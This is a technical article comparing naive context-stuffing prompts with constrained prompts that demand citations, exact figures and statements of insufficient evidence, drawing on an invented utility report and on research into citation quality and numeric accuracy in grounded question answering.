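# Prompts that require citations, exact numbers and admissions of insufficient evidence, compared with plain context stuffing

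## Two ways to ask a model to answer from documents

Grounded question answering means answering a question from supplied documents, so that a reader can check the answer against them. For example, an analyst may want one figure from an annual report, or a company may want a help desk that replies from its own manuals. Current systems use a large language model to write the answer. This is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a given text continues.

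A plain prompt contains only the documents and the question. A stricter prompt also includes instructions to cite the passage behind each claim, reproduce numbers exactly, and say so when the documents do not contain the answer.

### How a grounded answer comes about

The developer puts the documents, question and instructions one after another into a single text, the prompt. The model uses this text to compute a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Google's *Prompt design strategies* gives the example of an unfinished sentence about a dog that jumped over something, where "fence" has a probability of 0.77 and "ledge" 0.12. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

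The probabilities depend on the prompt and on the model's parameters, the numbers set in training. Parametric knowledge is what the model learned in training and can state without a document. Google's guide compares answers with and without a document, using a question about a router whose yellow light blinks slowly. Without a document, the model gives stock advice that starts with restarting the router and modem. With the troubleshooting guide in the prompt, it gives that guide's instruction for a slowly pulsing yellow light, which is to check the Ethernet cable.

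A model given a document can still draw on its parametric knowledge. Its answer can combine facts from the document with facts from training, and the wording may not show which is which. *Reference Text and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a course text from Aalto University, gives a model a short invented creation myth, asks for the capital of Finland, and tells it to write "Insufficient information" if the text does not contain the answer. The model does so, although it could have named Helsinki. The course adds that such instructions are not guaranteed to work and that the documents themselves may be wrong.

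In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. In other cases, the user pastes in the text. In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) treat these as separate approaches, "post-retrieval" and "in-context". They also point out that standard RAG does not by itself produce references to the retrieved documents.

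### Context stuffing as the baseline

Context stuffing means putting documents or passages in the prompt with the question, without rules for using them. The amount of text varies, and *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (2025) describes both ends of the range. Its full-document baseline gives the model all the available text. This keeps the passages in order and lowers the risk that a search will miss the relevant one, but it works only if the text fits in the context window, the amount a model can take in at once. Its "vanilla" RAG baseline splits the collection into chunks of at most 100 tokens, ranks them by similarity to the question, and adds the highest-ranked chunks to the prompt up to a fixed budget, such as 10,000 tokens.

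The baselines in that paper differ in the text they give the model, whereas a comparison of prompts keeps the text the same and changes only the instructions.

Stuffing is probably the default baseline because it is convenient. It needs no training or extra software, and context windows are now large enough to hold many reports in full. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1* puts that model's window at a million tokens. A developer can also produce a stuffing prompt by deleting every rule from a longer prompt. If nothing else changes, a difference in the answers then points to the rules.

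For question answering, a naive prompt is plain context stuffing: it contains the documents and only a request for an answer. A constrained prompt adds written rules on citation, numbers and insufficient evidence. Each rule that can be separated from the others is called a clause. The names have a precedent in *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (2026), where the "Naive" prompt is a request for a free summary of a machine's condition and the "Constrained" prompt adds explicit criteria for judging that condition.

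Many prompts in use fall between the two. Google's router prompt already tells the model to respond with only the text provided. The prompt in *AuthTrace* (2026), a study of questions about Chinese prose, numbers each piece of evidence, forbids fabrication and requires the model to state when the evidence is insufficient. It does not ask for citations and has no rule on figures. A report that a strict prompt beat a naive one is therefore hard to interpret without the wording of the naive prompt.

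### The two prompts, applied to a utility report

Take an invented utility whose annual report contains three relevant passages:

- P1: Revenue in 2024 was $41.2 million.
- P2: Revenue in 2025 was $46.8 million.
- P3: The company had a staff of 310 in 2024.

The table shows the parts of the two prompts in the order the model receives them. Both prompts include the passage labels, so only the clauses differ.

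| Part | Naive prompt | Constrained prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Read the passages and answer the question. | Read the passages and answer the question. |
| Citation clause | (none) | After each factual claim, give the label of the passage that supports it, for example (P2). If a claim needs several passages, give all their labels. Use only labels that appear below. |
| Number clause | (none) | Copy each figure exactly as the passage gives it, with its unit, scale and year. Do not round it. If the answer needs a calculation, show the figures you used and round only the result, to one decimal place. |
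| Insufficiency clause | (none) | Use only the passages, not other knowledge. If they do not hold enough information to answer, write "The evidence does not answer this question" and name what is missing. Do not substitute a figure for another year, place or company. |
| Documents | P1, P2 and P3, in full | P1, P2 and P3, in full |
| Question | The user's question | The user's question |

Each clause has a counterpart in AI companies' guidance to their customers. For documents placed in the prompt, OpenAI's *Citation formatting* recommends wrapping each block of text in a tag with a fixed identifier. The model should then cite only blocks in the prompt, never invent an identifier, and "never cite outside knowledge or outside authorities".

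There is less advice on figures. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* (2025) includes the rule "Never fabricate exact figures, line numbers, or external references when you are uncertain". It also suggests quoting or paraphrasing details such as dates and thresholds when the answer depends on them. For forms, it suggests leaving missing fields empty rather than guessing. The guide doesn't tell the model to keep the year with the figure or show a calculation, so the number clause above goes further than the published wording.

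Developers can borrow instructions for handling insufficient evidence from several published guides. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations* advises giving the model explicit permission to say "I don't know", and separately suggests telling it to use only the documents provided. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1* combines the two, as the insufficiency clause does, in one instruction to answer only from the documents and to reply with a fixed sentence if they don't contain the answer. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* asks developers to define what needs support, what counts as enough evidence and what the model should do when evidence is missing. It also warns that the model should not give a factual "no" just because evidence is missing.

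Published wording can also be too strict for the job. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* includes a sample prompt for a "strictly grounded assistant", which must not infer anything from the facts in the context and must "simply report them exactly as they appear". The same prompt appears in full in Google's *プロンプト設計戦略*, the Japanese version of its prompt guide, where it ends by telling the model to state that the information is unavailable unless the exact answer is "explicitly written in the context". That suits a request for a phone number, but taken literally it forbids the model to calculate how fast the utility's revenue grew, because the report gives two revenue figures but no growth rate. The number clause above therefore allows calculation.

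The companies disagree somewhat on where to put the rules. In its GPT-4.1 guide, OpenAI recommended repeating them before and after a long context, or placing them before it if they appear only once. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* tells developers to state each instruction once. Google recommends putting the main constraints at the start and the question after the documents, which is the order in the table. That order can change without the developer noticing. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, models from GPT-6.2 onward receive the text of the API's top-level "instructions" field after the input, not before it as earlier models did. With these models, a developer who wants the rules above the documents has to put them in a message at the start of the input.

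### Three questions and their answers

Three questions to the utility report call for three different operations. The revenue for 2025 is there to copy. The growth in revenue has to be derived:

(46.8 − 41.2) ÷ 41.2 = 5.6 ÷ 41.2 ≈ 0.136, or 13.6%.

The staff in 2025 is not in the report at all.

| Question | Good answer | Bad answer | Fault in the bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was revenue in 2025? | Revenue in 2025 was $46.8 million (P2). | Revenue was about $47 million. | It rounds the figure, drops the year and cites nothing. |
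| By how much did revenue grow from 2024 to 2025? | Revenue grew by 13.6%, from $41.2 million in 2024 (P1) to $46.8 million in 2025 (P2). | Revenue grew by 12.0% (P2). | It divides the increase by the 2025 figure instead of the 2024 figure, and cites only one of the two passages it needs. |
| How many staff did the company have in 2025? | The evidence does not answer this question. The report gives a staff of 310 for 2024 (P3) but no figure for 2025. | The company had a staff of 310 in 2025 (P3). | It presents the 2024 figure as the 2025 figure. |

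The bad answer about staff is the hardest of the three to catch. It cites a real passage, P3, and copies the number correctly, but the number is for the wrong year. A reader who does not open P3 has no reason to doubt the answer. P3 is out-of-scope evidence, meaning a true statement about a different year, place or entity from the one in the question.

The model could fail on the same questions in other ways. If the utility were a real company, the model might recall a 2025 staff figure from its training. Even if the figure were right, nobody could check it against the report. The model might also make the opposite mistake and reply that the evidence does not answer the growth question. Explicitly saying this in place of an answer is called an abstention. Abstaining is correct for the staff question but is an over-refusal for the growth question, because P1 and P2 together are sufficient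 context, meaning they contain enough information to answer it.

With the naive prompt, a capable model may well give $46.8 million, work out 13.6% and notice that the staff figure is missing, though it would have little reason to add the labels. The clauses add an explicit standard for the model to meet and a grader to apply.

### What kind of control a written rule is

The word "constrained" can mislead here, because engineers also use it for mechanisms that make certain outputs impossible. At each step the model computes

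p(next token | prompt, answer so far; θ),

where θ stands for the parameters. A written rule changes the prompt. It shifts the probabilities, often a good deal, but an uncited sentence or a wrong year remains a possible continuation.

Schreieder and colleagues distinguish training, which changes a model's parameters through pretraining or later fine-tuning on selected examples, from prompting, which guides an unaltered model at the moment of use. They count some form of training in 45% of the studies they reviewed, and leave open which citation habits a prompt alone can produce. The distinction is less clear in commercial systems, since a company may already have trained its model on the pattern specified in the prompt. OpenAI, for example, recommends particular citation markers because, it says, they closely match those in its models' training.

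A restriction on decoding limits which tokens the software may pick, without changing the prompt or θ. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* describes one example, in which the developer supplies a formal grammar that the model's input to a tool must follow. Such a grammar could require every sentence to end in P1, P2 or P3, but it would not ensure that the cited text supports the sentence.

*Reasoning–Search–Augmented LLMs* (Poudel, Chapagain and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of grounding, based on how tightly a system binds its output to the evidence. Best-effort grounding gives the model the evidence, but no claim needs explicit support and the system prescribes no response when evidence is lacking. Soft grounding discourages unsupported statements, for example through rewards in training or a round of critique and revision, but does not rule them out. Hard grounding requires the system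 to support, cite, revise or withhold each claim when it cannot establish adequate evidence. Hard grounding seems to be uncommon, since all 13 of the search systems at the centre of the review use best-effort or soft grounding. The review's example of hard grounding, GopherCite, comes from outside that group. Its developers trained it to quote its sources and to abstain when support was insufficient.

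The naive prompt is clearly best-effort grounding. The constrained prompt is harder to classify because Poudel and colleagues do not list written instructions among the mechanisms for soft grounding. It is worded like a hard contract, telling the model to cite every claim and withhold the answer if the evidence is missing, but it provides only soft grounding because nothing stops the model from breaking these rules. Anthropic also suggests having the model look for a quotation to support each claim after drafting and delete the claims that have none. This adds a round of revision, so it fits the soft degree more clearly, but the model can still fail to follow the instruction. Hard grounding requires something outside the prompt to withhold answers that break the rules, which in most applications means a program that checks each answer before the user sees it.

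## Requiring a citation for each claim

A developer writing a prompt that requires citations has to decide how to label the evidence, how much text each citation covers, and whether the model cites as it writes or a second step adds the citations.

### Choosing the format

The source text needs labels that the model can cite. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, numbered every line of the supplied text and asked for line numbers. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, split their sources into 100-word passages and numbered those that the search returned. If the labels follow the order of the search results, a label such as P2 refers to a different passage for each question, so the program has to save the passages with the answer.

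Telling the model which lines it may cite is also worthwhile. In one test on scientific papers, Banerjee and colleagues put each paper's title and abstract above the retrieved paragraphs, and about 44% of the citations pointed to a title or abstract. An abstract often paraphrases the answer, but the test's reference evidence came from the body of the paper. They changed the prompt to forbid citing titles and abstracts but kept both as context.

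A citation can point to a whole document, a line or short passage, or a verbatim quote. Citing a whole document is easiest for the model but least useful for the reader, who still has to find the relevant sentence. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, asked two small open-weight models for both a document identifier and a supporting quote. They scored the identifiers and quotes separately against reference annotations using F1, which combines the share of citations that are right and the share of reference citations that the model found. On ExpertQA, a set of questions from 32 fields, Qwen3-8B scored 56 for documents and less than 6 for quotes with only the prompt to guide it.

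Citing a line or short passage is a reasonable default, since the reader has little to search and the model has little to copy. A verbatim quote also lets the reader check the claim without opening the source, and a program can test whether the quoted words occur there. But quotes make the answer longer, and a short one can leave out a condition or date that the claim depends on. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, paired each quote with the identifier of its section. They also told models to write every claim as a complete sentence before attaching the citation, so that the answer would still make sense with all the citations removed. Without that rule, a model can quote the source instead of stating the claim.

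A citation clause should anticipate two problems that Yeginbergen and colleagues found. Their models often answered yes-or-no questions without citing anything, so the clause should state that a bare "yes" needs a citation too. On a set of biomedical questions with five documents each, 81.8% of the citations went to the first two, which the researchers attribute to a bias towards early text.

The remaining choice is when to cite. In *generation-time citation*, the model writes the answer and its citations together. In *post-hoc citation*, it drafts the answer first, and a second step finds passages to cite. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared the two on four datasets in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*. On questions from Gao and colleagues' collection, the most elaborate post-hoc method included 75% of the reference citations, while its generation-time counterpart included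 37%. On FEVER, a set of short claims to verify, generation-time citation scored 94% for correctness but included 27% of the reference citations, while post-hoc citation scored about 75% on both measures. Saxena and colleagues recommend post-hoc citation for most high-stakes work and generation-time citation where precision matters most.

That advice comes from tests that ran nearly all the methods on Llama-3.1-8B, a small and weak open-weight model. Under both approaches, human raters found citations that were fabricated or pointed outside the collection in roughly 40% of outputs. The tasks also differed on FEVER, where the post-hoc methods received a finished statement while the generation-time methods had to write one.

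Post-hoc citation has a more basic problem when the model drafts without the documents, because the passages found afterward may not support what it wrote. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer without retrieved passages, then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. The answers contained 38.3% of the expected facts, against 40.4% for answers written from retrieved passages, but the attached passages fully supported only 26.7% of the statements, against 73.6%. Even when an attached passage supports a sentence, this shows only that the two agree, since the model may never have read the passage.

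When the documents are already in the prompt, it is simpler to have the model cite them as it writes. A second step can then correct the output. Yeginbergen and colleagues replaced each slightly misquoted passage with the closest match in the cited document, which raised Qwen3-8B's quote score on one dataset from 12.8 to 61.9. The same repair lowered another model's score on biomedical questions from 28.8 to 20.9. Developers can also restrict decoding to real labels and copied text.

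### Validity, support, precision and recall

A citation is valid if the cited passage exists among the supplied documents. It has support if that passage establishes the claim. A program can check validity by looking up the label, but judging support requires reading the passage.

In 2023, Gao and colleagues released ALCE, the first reproducible benchmark for scoring citations automatically. They used a natural language inference model, which judges whether one text entails another. Write φ(*premise*, *claim*) = 1 if the premise entails the claim and 0 if it does not. For a statement *s* with a set of citations *C*:

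- *Citation recall* is 1 if *C* is not empty and φ(all passages in *C* together, *s*) = 1. Otherwise it is 0. The score for an answer is the average over its statements.
- *Citation precision* is 1 for a citation *c* if *s* has a recall of 1 and *c* is not irrelevant. The citation is irrelevant if φ(*c*, *s*) = 0 and φ(the other passages in *C*, *s*) = 1, meaning that it does not support the statement alone and the others do so without it. The score for an answer is the average over its citations.

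Suppose a model writes four sentences about the invented utility, whose report gives its revenue for 2024 (P1) and 2025 (P2) and its staff for 2024 (P3).

| Statement | Citations | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue grew from $41.2 million in 2024 to $46.8 million in 2025. | P1, P2, P3 | 1 | P1: 1; P2: 1; P3: 0 |
| The company had a staff of 310 in 2025. | P3 | 0 | P3: 0 |
| It plans to open a second plant. | P4 | 0 | P4: 0 |
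| In 2024 it took in about $133,000 per employee. | (none) | 0 | (none) |

The sentence in the first row needs both P1 and P2 for support, so both count as relevant, while P3 adds nothing. The second row's citation is valid but doesn't support the sentence, because P3 is about a different year. The third row's citation is invalid because there is no P4. The last sentence is correct (41.2 million ÷ 310 ≈ 132,900) but scores zero because it cites nothing the reader can check.

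Citation validity is 4 out of 5, or 80%. Recall is 1 out of 4, or 25%, and precision is 2 out of 5, or 40%. Reporting only citation validity would make the system look good on this answer, although three of the four sentences lack support.

Gao and colleagues point out that their precision rule wrongly counts a passage that supports part of a statement as irrelevant whenever the other passages support the whole statement. A model can also get nearly perfect citation scores by copying the first passage and citing it, so they scored correctness and fluency as well. In their results, which are now out of date, the ChatGPT of early 2023 reached a citation recall of 73.6% and a precision of 72.5% on ALCE's ambiguous factual questions. On questions that needed longer explanations, even the best models lacked complete support about half the time.

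Saxena and colleagues use the terms precision and recall for a different measurement, which compares the model's citations with a reference list without checking whether one text entails another. Banerjee and colleagues' strict evidence score requires every reference line to appear among the cited lines but ignores extra ones, so the first sentence in the table would get full credit even though it also cites P3. Comparison with a list takes little effort and is repeatable, but it penalises a model that cites a different passage containing the same fact.

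### Whether citing improves the answer

Citations make an answer easier to check. Banerjee and colleagues tested whether asking a model for citations also makes its answer more likely to be right. In their approach, *evidence-based generation*, the model returns an answer and the numbers of the lines that support it. They score the answer and the evidence separately, and also compute a joint score that counts a response only if both are correct.

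The running example hides one sentence in a long text, which says that a character called Stuart has been vegan for years. The question is which character cannot eat Brandade, a dish made with salt cod. The answer-only prompt requires just the name "Stuart", while the citing prompt also requires the number of the line about him.

In the first test, each question needed two invented facts, such as which company launched a product and where that company was based. The researchers placed both among thousands of unrelated sentences, in texts of 10,000 to 1 million characters. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% of questions correctly at every length under both prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 93% and 100% up to 700,000 characters. Requiring citations made no measurable difference, but the models had almost no room to improve.

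Banerjee and colleagues also ran a harder test adapted from NoLiMa, a benchmark in which the question and the relevant sentence share few words. They report that the citing prompt raised accuracy by 9 to 19 percentage points for Claude Sonnet and Gemini models on texts of 300,000 to 900,000 characters. Among open-weight models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning gained 3 to 12 points and GLM-5.2 gained up to 16, while GPT-OSS-120B did not benefit.

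The detailed results are less even than that summary. Each score for a given model, length and question type rests on 16 cases, so one case moves it by 6.25 points. With the citing prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost accuracy at 600,000 and 700,000 characters, and lost 18.75 points on both types of question at 900,000. GPT-4o fell by 31 to 44 points on the harder questions at lengths between 200,000 and 400,000 characters. "No benefit" understates the loss for GPT-OSS-120B, which dropped between 12.5 and 43.75 points on the harder questions at every length up to 100,000 characters.

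Nor can citation alone take the credit or the blame, because the two prompts differ in several ways:

| | Answer-only prompt | Citing prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | No citation | All lines the answer is based on |
| Outside knowledge | Allows "strong, logical inferences" | Only information from the context |
| If the text has no answer | No instruction | Answer "NA" |
| Output | The final answer, without reasoning | JSON, a machine-readable format, with line numbers and answer |

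Some of these differences could lower accuracy. The text about Stuart does not explain that Brandade contains fish or that vegans avoid it, so a model that followed the context-only rule strictly would have to answer "NA". Other differences could raise accuracy. The example in the citing prompt gives the line numbers before the answer, so a model that follows this order has to select its evidence first. This explanation fits Banerjee and colleagues' description of citation as a scaffold for reasoning, but separating the effects would require prompts that add one instruction at a time.

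A second experiment came close to this, using questions that require several news articles. Both prompts asked for JSON and gave the same instructions, except for the citation field. Each text contained all the articles needed plus 20 others, and was about 241,000 characters long.

| Model | Questions | Correct, answer only | Correct, with citations | Change in points | Answer and all evidence correct |
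|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50 | 82% | 86% | +4 | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 68% | 82% | +14 | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 80% | 78% | −2 | 28% |
| GLM-5.2 | 200 | 88% | 88.5% | +0.5 | 30% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 200 | 75% | 54% | −21 | 2% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 200 | 75.5% | 48.2% | about −27 | 5.5% |

With 50 questions, the change for GPT-5 amounts to two questions and the change for Gemini 3 Flash to one. Sonnet's gain looks more reliable. Banerjee and colleagues repeated the test with retrieved passages instead of full articles, using six different amounts of text, and Sonnet scored 6 to 24 points higher with citations every time. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored higher at some amounts and lower at others. The losses for GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron are far larger than the sampling error of 6 to 7 points on each score. The citation requirement seems to have made answering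 harder for these weaker models.

Letting the model reason first helped more reliably. On the harder NoLiMa questions, a prompt that asked for up to three sentences of reasoning and no citations beat the citing prompt by an average of 27.2 points. Adding the same reasoning step to the citing prompt recovered 12.3 points, which still left it about 15 points behind. The context-only rule may explain much of that gap, since these questions depend on outside knowledge, but the result hardly supports the general claim that citing makes answers more accurate. A developer who needs citations should probably let the model reason before it writes them.

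Some models also tended to cite only part of the evidence. In another version of the test, the text included both the character's diet and the contents of the dish. GPT-4o cited the diet in 71.3% of cases and the contents in 20.9%. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 64.6% and 21.4%. Gemini 3 Flash cited each fact more than 99% of the time, and GPT-5 cited each at least 95% of the time. One likely cause of the omissions is that a model which already knows that Brandade contains fish doesn't look for that fact in the text, so its citations give the reader only half of the argument.

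When the researchers changed the second fact to contradict common knowledge, for example by stating that falafel contains minced lamb, average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 69.2% and the joint score fell from 49.9% to 44.0%. The same shortfall appeared on real text in the news questions, where Sonnet 4.5 answered 82% correctly with the citing prompt but also cited every reference line for only 8%. The citation clause should therefore tell the model to cite each passage that a multi-step answer depends on, even those that state the obvious.

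### Quotes that are real but incomplete

Verbatim quotes let the reader see the evidence next to the claim. To test whether the quotes support the claims, Zhang and colleagues ran 14 models on 222 synthetic questions drawn from four American clinical guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. One model retrieved the relevant sections in advance, so all 14 worked from the same text. The prompt asked for two or three short sentences, with a quote after each clinical claim.

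Every claim then went through three checks. The first was whether a citation covered it. Next, a program checked whether the quote occurred in the cited section, allowing for differences in formatting and for ellipses. Finally, an LLM judge, a language model that grades the output of another, decided whether the quotes supported all of the claim, part of it or none. A claim that passed every check counted as *certified*.

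Most models did well until the last stage. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quote to 98.0% of its claims, but only 37.1% were fully supported. In one answer, it recommended low-dose aspirin to reduce a pregnant patient's risk of preeclampsia, "started from 12 weeks' gestation". The quote gave the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not the starting time. Added details like this accounted for most of the shortfall for every model. Less often, a model turned a weak recommendation into a strong one, or applied advice for one group of patients to everyone.

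When the judge searched the sections that Opus 5 had been given, it found the missing evidence for most of the partly supported claims. Counting that evidence would have raised the share of claims with full support to 85.1%. So the model had mostly failed to quote the words behind these details rather than invented them. This was partly because it wrote long sentences. Of its cited claims, 52% ran to 35 words or more, against 29% for GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.4 also did better on sentences of under 25 words, with full support for 81.0% of cited claims against 59.3% for Opus 5. A rule of one point per sentence might help, though Zhang and colleagues did not test it.

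The wording of the prompt contributed to the problem. The original instruction was to give "a SHORT verbatim passage copied from the section text". The researchers reran all the models with only that instruction changed, to request a passage "that supports EVERY point the claim makes". Among claims with a genuine quote, the share with full support rose for every model, by 11.3 points on average, and the quotes became about 27% longer. The table shows the effect on certified claims for eight of the models.

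| Model | Claims with a genuine quote, original prompt | Certified, first run | Certified, average of three runs | Certified, revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 79.9% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 78.4% | 88.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 70.7% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 96.5% | 60.3% | 65.3% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 41.2% | 54.0% |
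| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 36.7% | 45.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 25.8% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 13.0% | 8.3% |

Zhang and colleagues measured the change in certified claims against the first run, and it ranged from −4.8 points for GPT-4.1 mini to +18.3 for GPT-5.4 mini. For most models the first run was a little worse than the average of three, so this comparison overstates the benefit of the new wording. Measured against the three-run averages, the mean gain across all 14 models falls from about 9 points to about 7. That is still a good gain from changing a few words, and because nothing else in the prompt changed, the comparison isolates the effect of a citation clause better than most do.

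GPT-4.1 mini was the exception. With the stricter wording, it cited fewer of its claims and copied fewer quotes correctly, so it lost more at the early stages than it gained at the last. It had also tended to put all its citations at the end of the answer, where the scoring credited them only to the nearest claim. When the researchers let a citation cover up to five preceding claims, the model's coverage under the original prompt rose from 49.6% to 86.3%. A prompt for a small model may therefore need to explain where to put citations as fully as what to quote.

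The exact scores depend on the judge. The main judge agreed with one human annotator on 91% of a sample of 70 claims and with another on 89%. A second judge, Grok 4.3, was stricter. It rated 64.1% of GPT-5.4's cited claims as fully supported, compared with 76.9% for the main judge, and 29.6% of Opus 5's, compared with 37.8%. GPT-5.4 scored well above Opus 5 with both judges. The questions also favoured the models, because each came from a section of the guidelines that contained the answer. A claim that a guideline fully supports can still be clinically wrong if the guideline is out of date.

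### Asking a model to check citations

*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) measured a language model's errors in checking legal citations, which often name a page as well as a case. Verma took about 2,000 citations from American court opinions and 750 from legal briefs, and altered some of them. In the easy version, the altered citations pointed to an unrelated case. In the hard version, they pointed to the right case but the wrong page. The model read each passage and the cited text, and decided whether the text supported the passage.

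The 14 model configurations caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases, but only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. A wrong page from the right case usually concerns the same dispute, and the models often accepted this shared topic as support. In about two-thirds of the errors it missed, GPT-5 asserted that the page "expressly states" something that was not there. Many passages attributed a direct quotation to the cited page. In 92% of those that GPT-5 wrongly accepted, the quotation was not on the page, which a text search would have shown.

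Verma then wrote a *page-grounded* prompt. In it, he told the model to check that quoted words appear in the cited text, to judge whether the cited page itself supports the claim, and to report that a page expressly states something only if it contains those words or a close paraphrase. He also added an example of a page that is on the right topic but doesn't support the claim. Every model caught more wrong pages, with gains of about 10 to 28 points on court opinions and 7 to 36 on briefs. But every model also rejected more good citations, with these false positives rising by 1 to 25 points.

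Verma concludes that the prompt made the models more sceptical but not more selective. His figures for court opinions can be read slightly more favourably, because in 13 of the 14 configurations, all except Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of errors caught rose by more than the share of good citations rejected. Some of the rejected citations that were labelled good may also contain real errors, since legal analysts agreed with the labels on only 84% to 88% of a small sample.

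In practice, the cost depends on how rare errors are. Take 1,000 citations, of which 50 point to the wrong page, and apply the court-opinion rates:

| Model and prompt | Wrong pages caught, out of 50 | Good citations flagged, out of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, basic | 19 | 106 |
| GPT-4.1, page-grounded | 33 | 216 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, basic | 18 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, page-grounded | 26 | 48 |

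With GPT-4.1, a lawyer would have to review about twice as many flags to find 14 more errors. With Claude Opus 4.6, the lawyer would find 8 more errors by reviewing 17 more flags, a much better ratio, but would still miss nearly half the wrong pages.

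## Keeping the numbers as the source gives them

An answer can cite the right passage and still get the number wrong. *Numeric fidelity* means that a stated number agrees with its source in value, unit, scale, period and subject, or follows correctly from numbers in the source. A citation makes some of these easier to check than others.

### How a number goes wrong

The table shows seven errors in answers about the utility's revenue ($41.2 million in 2024, P1; $46.8 million in 2025, P2) and staff (310 in 2024, P3). The last column assumes the reader opens the cited passages.

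| Error | Faulty answer | Does the citation expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Miscopied digits | Revenue in 2025 was $48.6 million (P2). | Yes. P2 gives $46.8 million. |
| Lost scale or unit | Revenue in 2025 was $46.8 thousand (P2). | Yes, because P2 includes the word "million". |
| Wrong period | Revenue in 2025 was $41.2 million (P1). | Yes, because P1 includes the year. |
| Wrong subject | The parent company's revenue in 2025 was $46.8 million (P2). | No. P2 does not name the company. |
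| Undisclosed rounding | Revenue in 2025 was $47 million (P2). | Yes, though a reader may let it pass. |
| Faulty arithmetic | Revenue grew by 12.0% from 2024 to 2025 (P1, P2). | Only if the reader redoes the calculation. |
| Invention | The company had a staff of 352 in 2025 (P1, P2, P3). | Partly. No passage contains 352, but it could pass for a calculation. |

The figure of 352 comes from assuming that staff grew as fast as revenue: 310 × 46.8 ÷ 41.2 ≈ 352. The inputs are real and the arithmetic is right, but nothing in the report supports the assumption.

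The citations work well here partly because P1 to P3 are complete sentences. In a real annual report, revenue would usually be in a table row such as "Revenue 46.8 41.2", with the years in the column headings and "in millions of dollars" above the table. If a retrieval system supplied only the row, nobody could use it to check whether an answer had the right year or scale. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar loss of context, in which a passage about typhoons mentioned "the country" but never named the Philippines, so the search ranked it too low. A developer can attach the company, document title, table heading and units to every passage before adding it to the prompt.

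Figures copied exactly from a source are still wrong if they belong to another company, and a reader may not notice the error if the company's name is left out. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) describes a model that analysed Amadeus IT Group using the financial statements of a different company, Amadeus Fire AG.

An answer can also keep a number but change its meaning by altering the unit or dropping a condition. *Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) lists such errors in answers about safety regulations. In one, a limit of 70 MPa becomes 70 bar, a tenth of the pressure. In another, the answer leaves out the condition that a rule applies only above 50 MPa. Liu and colleagues trained the model to avoid these errors, so their results don't show how well a prompt instruction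 would work.

How often each error occurs depends on the task. In *FinMMDocR* (2025), a benchmark of questions about financial documents with text and images, only 5 of 100 analysed errors were arithmetic, and problems reading the document were the most common. In *FinanceReasoning* (2025), a benchmark of financial calculations, models rarely extracted the wrong figure, but they chose the wrong formula more often as the questions got harder.

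Better retrieval may also change the mix of errors. *FinSAgent* (2026) describes a system for answering questions about American company filings. On one set of questions, precision errors, such as bad rounding or mismatched currencies, made up 15% of its mistakes (about four of roughly 26) but none of the mistakes of simpler systems. The analysis gave each mistake a single main cause, so precision errors in the simpler systems could have been counted as retrieval failures.

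### The number clause, rule by rule

The number clause in the constrained prompt tells the model to copy figures exactly and show the inputs to any calculation. A fuller version has four rules:

1. Copy each figure exactly as the source gives it, with its unit, scale and period, and state what it measures. Keep words such as "about", "more than" and "at least". Do not round or convert it.
2. Quote the sentence or table row that contains the figure. For a table row, include the column heading and any note on units.
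3. If the answer needs a calculation, list the inputs with their citations, write the formula, and then give the result. Round only the result, to one decimal place.
4. If a figure is missing, say so. Do not estimate it or treat it as zero. Calculate a figure only when the inputs determine it.

The copying rule is meant to prevent miscopied digits, missing units and undisclosed rounding. A prompt in *MARCH* (2026), a system in which models check one another's answers, suggests a good test of whether a sentence gives enough context. For every critical number in an answer, a model must write a question whose only possible answer is that number. If 50 people will take the bar exam in Beijing in 2025, the question "How many people will take the bar exam in 2025?" fails because it leaves out the place. An answer that gives revenue as "$46.8 million" without a year would fail the same test.

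Forbidding conversions removes a calculation that the model could get wrong and makes the answer easier to check. In *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers* (2026), a neural fact-checker scored 36.5% on a test of equivalent quantities in different forms, such as 1,500 grams and 1.5 kilograms. Training on such examples raised its score to 98.2%. If users need another unit, the prompt can ask for the original figure, then the converted one with the working shown.

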